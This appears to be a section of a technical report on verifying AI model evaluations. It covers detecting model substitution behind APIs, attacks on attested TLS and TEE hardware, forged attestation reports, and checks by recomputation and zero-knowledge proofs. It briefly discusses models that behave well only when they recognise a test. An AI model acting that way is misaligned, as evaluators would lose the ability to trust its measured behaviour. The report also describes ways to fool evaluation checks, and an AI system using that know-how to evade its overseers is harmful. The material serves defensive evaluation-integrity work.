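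*API-TAIL* (2026) calls small-scale partial substitution the hard case for detection, and the bound by Su and colleagues shows why. If a fraction ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the average difference between the honest and dishonest services falls from ε to ρε, so the limit on a judge's advantage after N answers falls from Nε to Nρε.

An honest provider can also appear to have substituted another model. Providers choose their own sampling temperature, system prompt and software, usually without documenting them, and *API-TAIL* warns that comparing outputs with one reference set-up confuses these choices with substitution. The paper's own test allows for them, but the auditor needs the weights to calculate how likely the advertised model was to produce each answer. An evaluator can do this for models with downloadable weights, but could also run those models without the API. Few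 outsiders could do it for a proprietary model.

*AgentProv* (2026) tests for model substitution by looking at which tools an agent chooses rather than the text it writes, because a provider's system prompt can make text-based tests wrongly flag an honest service. It detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a different system prompt or sampling setting may also change the choice of tools. The 630 detections therefore don't show how often the test would wrongly flag an honest provider.

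A dishonest provider can also prepare for the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research in which providers escaped detection by mixing models at random or treating benchmark questions differently. Its own test sends ordinary-looking questions once each, so that a provider can't easily tell an audit from normal use. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites an attack called GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to pass for another in tests that identify models by their answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that methods based only on outputs often fail against realistic substitution.

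These tests are useful for deciding which services to investigate further. To prove which model produced the answers, the provider has to load the weights into a TEE that hashes them. If the provider won't do this, the published claim should be only that a service at a certain address, under a certain name, gave these answers on this date.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Before sending secret questions, the evaluator has to know that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine described in the attestation report. Such connections normally use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The two computers first agree on encryption keys in an exchange called the handshake. Attested TLS combines the handshake with an attestation report, but in several designs the connection could still end at a third machine.

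The table follows the definitions by Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an IETF draft on remote attestation.

| Attack | What goes wrong | What the attacker needs | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The evaluator accepts an old report that no longer describes the machine | An earlier report | A new nonce from the evaluator |
| Diversion | A connection meant for one provider reaches a compromised machine elsewhere | The attestation key of any genuine machine | Proof of which chip signed the report and who manages it |
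| Relay | An attacker presents a genuine machine's report as its own | Secret material that the report relies on, such as a leaked private key | A report tied to the secrets of the current connection |

In a relay, the attacker can read the questions, pass them to the real TEE and return the real result, which leaves the score unchanged. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* points out that the client may get the answer it expected after the data has already leaked. In an evaluation, the first sign of the leak might be that the next version of the model does suspiciously well. An attacker who diverts the session can also falsify the result, because they control the machine that signs it.

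*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses ProVerif, a program that checks protocols mathematically, to analyse seven ways of tying an attestation report to the handshake. All seven allowed relay attacks, because none tied the report securely to the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's WhatsApp system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI work, is also affected. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists its vulnerable versions as 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, and records no known exploitation. In July 2026, the developers of one affected draft standard withdrew it.

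How serious this attack is depends on how easily a private key can leak from a TEE. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a well-designed connection is at risk only if someone physically extracts a key, but this sets aside leaks through bugs in the protected software. Sardar and colleagues say the attack works without physical access. The WhatsApp audit gives reason to take software leaks seriously, since malicious code running inside a TEE may be able to read its keys.

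Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake and tying it to a value derived from that connection's secrets. Sardar knows of no attack on this method but says a formal proof is still in progress, whereas Spina and colleagues describe its resistance to relay attacks as proven. Sardar's more cautious description seems safer until someone publishes the proof. *Session Attestation* instead ties the report to the connection's temporary key material and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds.

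A gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic also breaks the link, even if nobody is attacking. Spina and colleagues suggest a gateway that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, or a second layer of encryption that ends inside the TEE. The Cambridge procedure already has that second layer, but it still depends on the private key staying in the TEE.

Encryption alone can't stop a connection from being diverted to a compromised machine with a genuine chip. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura used formal analysis to find this weakness in an Intel protocol and a draft standard. heise online reports a similar gap in the WhatsApp system, whose attestation was not tied to processors that Meta controlled. As a remedy, Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique number of each chip it manages. The evaluator compares this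 number with the one in the attestation evidence, which took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The evaluator still has to trust the organisation's list of chips and its physical security.

Freshness is the easiest of these properties to check, but even large projects can miss it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the lack of freshness guarantees in the attestation as a high-severity finding.

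### A faithful run of a bad test

A TEE runs a faulty harness as reliably as a good one. Suppose the grader takes the first capital letter from A to D in each reply as the model's choice. A model that begins every reply with "Answer:" then appears to choose A every time. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores about 25% however much it knows. The attestation is still valid, because the measurement matches the harness that both sides approved.

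The rehearsal can catch such errors if it uses mock models with known scores. A model that always answers correctly should score 100%, one that always answers wrongly should score 0%, and one that guesses among four choices should score about 25%. The mock answers should vary in wording, as real replies do, or they may never trigger the errors. In the real run, nobody will see that the grader parsed "Answer: C" as an A if only the total score leaves the TEE.

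Loose grading rules, like those that let cheats through in the SplitBench experiments, are harder to find, because the harness does exactly what its developers wrote. A reviewer can look for them by reading a random sample of the answers that passed, but the parties must agree beforehand to release that sample or let someone inspect it confidentially.

Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, makes a correctly calculated score overstate the model's ability. If the model has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 questions and gets 60% of the others right, it answers 340 correctly and scores 68%. Trask and colleagues cite research by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that scores were inflated more in larger models and with more contamination. A hash of the weights identifies the model but doesn't show what data it was trained on.

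An evaluator can rule out contamination by writing the questions after the model owner anchors the hash of the weights. Those weights cannot have been trained on the questions, and the TEE can confirm that it tested the same weights. The questions must be new, because much of what the model memorised from old questions would still help with reworded ones. For an older test, the evaluator can compare the score with one from 500 new questions of the same difficulty. A drop from 68% to 60% would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a problem but doesn't prove that contamination caused the drop.

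Hashes also can't expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its weights are the same in ordinary use. A TEE could make a test easier to recognise if the model has no network access and none of its usual tools there, though nobody appears to have measured this. Evaluators can examine the model's internals, make the prompts and tools resemble ordinary use, and compare the results with records of real use where privacy rules allow it.

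## Attacks on the hardware, and how to limit the damage

Every guarantee described so far depends on the chip keeping its secrets and controlling access to its memory. Between autumn 2025 and November 2026, researchers defeated these protections on Intel and AMD servers, often with cheap equipment or none.

The attacks fall into two groups, bus attacks and software attacks. A bus attack requires someone to open the server and put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. A software attack requires control of the hypervisor, and often of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A cloud company already has that control, and TEEs are supposed to protect against it.

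The table's entries for WireTap and Battering RAM follow a comparison by the equipment maker Keysight (2025). The other entries come mainly from the researchers' own publications: *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), and the project pages *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*. AMD's dates for fixing Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

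| Attack and date | Chips affected | Access and equipment cost | Memory read? | Memory changed? | Reports forged? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, about $1,000 | Enough to extract attestation keys | No | Yes | Outside Intel's threat model |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access, under $50 | Yes, on SGX | Yes, on SGX | Yes, on SEV-SNP | Outside both companies' threat models |
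| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Enough to extract keys | No | Yes, on Intel | Outside both threat models; AMD plans no fix |
| Milan root secret, May 2026 | AMD EPYC "Milan" (7003 series) | Control of the host's software and firmware, no equipment | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for any firmware version | AMD issued a security notice |
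| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Control of the host's software and one brief visit, $159 in parts | Yes, in TDX's default mode | Yes, in TDX's default mode | Yes, on TDX in both modes | Outside both threat models |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD EPYC: shown on Zen 5, possible on Zen 3 and 4 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firmware dated 12 August; platform update due in December |
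| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD EPYC | Control of the hypervisor, no equipment | Register contents and some memory | No | No | Microcode dated 12 August; platform update due in November |

Mior is one of a series of attacks that interfere with SEV-SNP while the machine is starting. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP. Fabricked followed in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), and AMD's fix for it does not stop Mior. *Staleus*, a related attack, does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no separate security processor like AMD's. However, Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November.

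### A valid-looking proof without a TEE

Suppose a model owner wants to publish 68.0% for the example run instead of 60.0%. It buys a server and extracts the chip's attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did on an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. It then tests a tuned variant on an ordinary computer, or invents 340 right answers. Finally, it writes the evaluator an attestation report with the right nonce and every expected measurement, and signs it with the extracted key.

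The evaluator does all the checks from the earlier example. The certificates lead back to Intel's root, Intel has revoked none of them, and RTMR2 now shows a4b7, the value for the approved harness, so the evaluator sends the questions. The owner can read them, and the score it returns carries a proof that looks valid even though no part of the run happened in a TEE. An anchored log doesn't help, because the forger wrote every entry in it.

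Chuang and colleagues ran a language-model application without any TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from theirs.

Other attacks get the chip to sign a false statement without extracting its key. With DDRop, an attacker can start a virtual machine containing any software and replace its launch measurement with that of an approved machine. Intel's software then signs the report. On TDX, the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware, but replacing that measurement is enough, because malicious firmware can record the approved hashes of the kernel and the harness in the other registers and then load something else. With Mior, the researchers likewise copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one.

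The Milan attack defeats one of the standard checks on a report from a Milan chip, that the firmware is the latest version. AMD derives a chip's signing key from both its root secret and the firmware version, so that outdated firmware can't sign as new firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which is enough to compute the key for every version.

Forgery also casts doubt on older results, since someone who extracts a key today can write a report that appears to be a year old. A dated entry in a public log helps to rule this out. However, an attack's publication date is a poor cut-off for trusting older reports. In a 2021 bulletin, AMD briefly acknowledged the flaw that made the Milan attack possible, but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin told AMD about their working exploit on 6 January 2026, but it stayed secret until May, and someone else could have found it in the meantime.

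### Losing secrecy and losing integrity

A run loses secrecy if an outsider can read its data, and integrity if an outsider can change its data or behaviour. Skyfall breaks only secrecy. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine after changing its software to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared. If a host used Skyfall to read the 500 questions, the model's answer to question 212 would still be B and the published 60.0% would still be right, but the evaluator would need new questions for the next test.

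StackWarp, another attack on AMD processors, lets a malicious host redirect a program inside a confidential virtual machine without reading the machine's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The host might, for example, make a grader skip a comparison. If the weights and questions are public, Skyfall reveals little of value, but the host could still use StackWarp to falsify the score.

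When the secret is a key, an attack on integrity can break confidentiality, and the reverse. StackWarp, an attack on integrity, recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. A host using Skyfall might be able to read the harness's signing key and sign a false score without changing anything in protected memory.

| What leaks | Effect on the score just published | Effect on later runs |
|---|---|---|
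| Weights | None | None on the scores, but the owner can't make the weights secret again |
| Questions | None, if the owner had already committed to the weights | Scores on the same questions may be too high |
| The harness's signing key | Someone could sign a different score for the same run | None, if the harness creates a new key at every launch |
| The chip's attestation key | Someone could have invented the whole run | No report from that chip is reliable |

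An evaluator may not notice that a virtual machine's memory has been copied. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The machine then kept running with its attestation status unchanged, so a second attestation report at the end of the run would not have revealed the attack.

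### Does physical access count?

Intel and AMD do not regard bus attacks as failures of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. They do defend against some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* explains that encryption protects the contents of memory chips removed from the server, but that both companies' threat models exclude active tampering with the bus.

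The exclusion follows from a design choice. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up guarantees that would have stopped these attacks. One was freshness, which lets the processor check whether encrypted data is the latest version or an old copy. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so existing processors will remain vulnerable.

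Critics point out that attacks have become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the equipment for a bus attack at about $170,000, whereas they spent less than $1,000 and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a report that the attack takes three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a technician could install an interposer, that someone could plant one while the server is in transit, and that a government could compel a data centre to give it access. Once the interposer is installed, DDRop needs only software.

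Critics can also point out that buyers take a risk when they dismiss an attack because it requires physical access, since software alone may later achieve the same result. In 2021, researchers extracted the AMD secrets by disturbing the chip's power supply, which normally means opening the case. Within five years, Shen and Qin got the same Milan secret using only software.

Defenders of trusted execution environments point out that a bus attack requires both a visit to the server and control of its software, and that data centres have guards, cameras and access records. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. Chip makers usually fix software attacks, and AMD has even patched a physical one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that fix as an extra layer of defence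 against an attack outside the threat model. The Mior researchers note that customers of ordinary virtual machines already trust their host, so the attack gives a host no new power over those machines.

That last point is weaker for evaluations, because a model owner that sends its weights to a TEE might never have sent them to an ordinary virtual machine. A broken TEE can therefore leave the owner worse off than having no TEE.

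Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who holds the server. If it is in the guarded data centre of a company with no interest in the score, an attacker needs an accomplice inside. If the model owner holds it, the owner already has physical access, chooses the technicians, controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and can afford the $159 cost. A valid report from such a machine is some evidence that no employee acting alone tampered with the run, but little evidence that the company itself didn't.

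Guarding the data centre is not enough if the evaluator accepts a report from any genuine chip. The evaluator also has to check which chip signed the report and where that chip is. In the forgery above, the model owner extracted a key from its own server and pretended that the run had taken place on the cloud company's server, which it never touched.

### Refusing old chips and firmware

The evaluator should refuse Milan chips whatever firmware version they report. This is practical because AMD uses separate certificates for each generation of processors, so a forger who has a Milan chip's secret can't use it to impersonate a newer chip. Refusing DDR4 servers as well would exclude the machines that WireTap and Battering RAM attacked.

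For newer chips, the evaluator can set a minimum firmware version that includes the latest fixes, and has to look up that version before every run. AMD's firmware against Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, and they then have to pass it on to data centres. Kovacs also reports that some fixes for November's vulnerabilities were still pending or unavailable. If an evaluation can't wait, the host can sometimes remove a risk by changing a setting. For instance, StackWarp depends on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. StackWarp's discoverers recommend switching hyperthreading off for work that needs high integrity.

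On Intel TDX, the evaluator can ask for the optional mode that adds check codes to memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this would stop DDRop from altering another customer's virtual machine, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The evaluator could therefore still be given a fake run that passes as genuine, even though the mode protects an honest run from being altered this way.

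None of these measures stops a bus attack completely. TEE.fail extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of up-to-date TDX.

### Signed statements of who holds the machine

An attestation report identifies the software and the chip, but not the building the chip is in. Several schemes add a signed statement about the building or the machine's owner. They include TEE Anchor, Sakurai's certificates for individual chips, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement of who owns a machine. Chuang and colleagues also recommend a list of specific processors in secure places, so that no other processor can obtain the secrets.

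Such a list would defeat the forger who extracted a key at home. Each chip has its own certificate, so a report signed with the stolen key still identifies the owner's server, which isn't on the list. The evaluator should check the GPU in a similar way, because Chuang and colleagues were able to use a GPU report from another computer.

*Proof of Cloud* relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a server started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and software in the confidential virtual machine links the TPM's signed record to Intel's attestation report. The link is meant to show that both came from the same physical machine, which would prevent an attacker from combining a real record from the data centre with a report from a server at home. The evaluator then depends on two companies, the chip maker and the cloud company. If someone breaks the link, the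 evaluator has only the ordinary protection of a TEE.

The researchers built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which has no registers for software loaded after launch.

These statements are only as reliable as their signers. A model owner can truthfully sign that it holds the server, which gives readers reason to be suspicious but doesn't make the run safer. In the Gemini pilot, a statement from Google Cloud would have come from the company that owned the model. An honest signer may also be mistaken, because the server might have arrived with an interposer inside, or someone might have extracted the key from a second-hand chip before the data centre bought it. Inspecting the server before the run would address the interposer but not the stolen key. Buying new chips directly from the maker makes an earlier theft less likely.

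The evaluator can reduce the risk further by choosing the server at random instead of letting the cloud company assign one. If the company lists 1,000 suitable machines and an attacker has modified one, a random choice shortly before the run has a 0.1% chance of hitting it. The company has to cooperate, and the evaluator has to check that the chip number in the report matches the chosen machine. This protects against a dishonest technician, but not if the company has modified all its machines.

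### Repeating the run on another maker's hardware

If an evaluation must give the same result on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, an attacker has to defeat both to falsify the score. The attacks that interfere with SEV-SNP's start-up are a good reason to consider this check, since they exploit AMD's design.

The second machine makes the score harder to falsify but the weights and questions easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each machine. To falsify the result unnoticed, the attacker must break both, and the chance of that is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). To steal the weights or questions, the attacker must break at least one, and the chance of that is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

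The chances are not really independent. DDRop affects both companies' processors, though AMD's less severely, and both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs and the same harness. If both machines are in the same building, the same technician can reach them. Using two cloud companies as well as two chip makers avoids this, but gives another company a chance to steal the secrets.

The parties should compare the answers to each question rather than just the totals, because two runs could both score 300 by getting different questions right. They also need to decide beforehand how many mismatches to tolerate, because different hardware can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which word the model picks. With a sampling temperature of 0 and the same type of GPU, most answers should match.

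### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An evaluator can also check a run without relying on a secret stored in a chip. The operator runs the test on an ordinary machine, committing to a hash of the weights before seeing the questions and to a hash of the complete log when the run ends. The evaluator then picks some questions at random, and a party that both sides trust reruns them on the committed weights. If a logged answer is false, the new result should differ.

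The order of these steps is essential. An operator who knew the sample in advance could answer those questions honestly and falsify the others.

If the operator altered a of the 500 answers and the checker recomputes k of them, the probability that the sample contains at least one altered answer is

P = 1 − C(500 − a, k) / C(500, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Altered answers | Rise in the score | 50 recomputed | 100 recomputed | 250 recomputed |
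|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 points | 93% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 point | 41% | 67% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.2 points | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Recomputing a tenth of the answers would therefore probably expose the change from 60.0% to 65.0%. It would often miss a change of one point, but that is smaller than the error from the choice of questions. An operator who tested a tuned variant instead of the committed model would be easier to catch, since many of the variant's answers would differ.

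Rounding makes long answers harder to compare, because once the rerun picks one different word, the rest of the text may differ too. The checker can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and testing whether the model was likely to choose each word. This is also faster, because a GPU can process all the words of a finished text at once. However, the checker has to allow some tolerance, and a careful cheater could keep their changes small enough to pass.

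Unlike a TEE, the method doesn't protect secrets. The operator sees all the questions during the run, so the evaluator needs new ones each time. The checker also needs the weights, which the owner could keep on its own premises, on an offline computer that both sides have inspected and watch during the check. The weights' safety then depends on locks and people instead of a chip. This arrangement suits a developer that tests its own model for a regulator, because the weights need not leave the building and a TEE in the developer's hands proves little.

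### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to show anyone the weights. The model owner publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash. For each answer, the owner computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the given question. The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

The guarantee is mathematical, so it holds whoever has the server, and no interposer or firmware flaw can break it. To forge a proof, an attacker would have to break the underlying cryptography or find an error in the proof software. The evaluator can grade the proved answers itself, which also removes any doubt about the grader.

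Like recomputation, this doesn't hide the questions from the model owner, who has to process them. It also doesn't show that customers receive the model that was evaluated, unless the owner supplies proofs for its ordinary service too.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Without a proof, a GPU completes such a pass in about a second or less. A multiple-choice question answered with a single letter needs only one pass, so proving the answers to 500 questions would take up to 125 hours on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, or an agent that writes thousands of words per task, would take far longer. The zkLLM figure is two years old, and newer systems may be considerably faster.

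Sampling can reduce the work here as well. If the owner first commits to all 500 answers and the evaluator then asks for proofs of 50 chosen at random, the work falls to about 12.5 hours. If 25 answers were altered, the chance of catching at least one is again 93%, and this time nobody outside the company has to see the weights.
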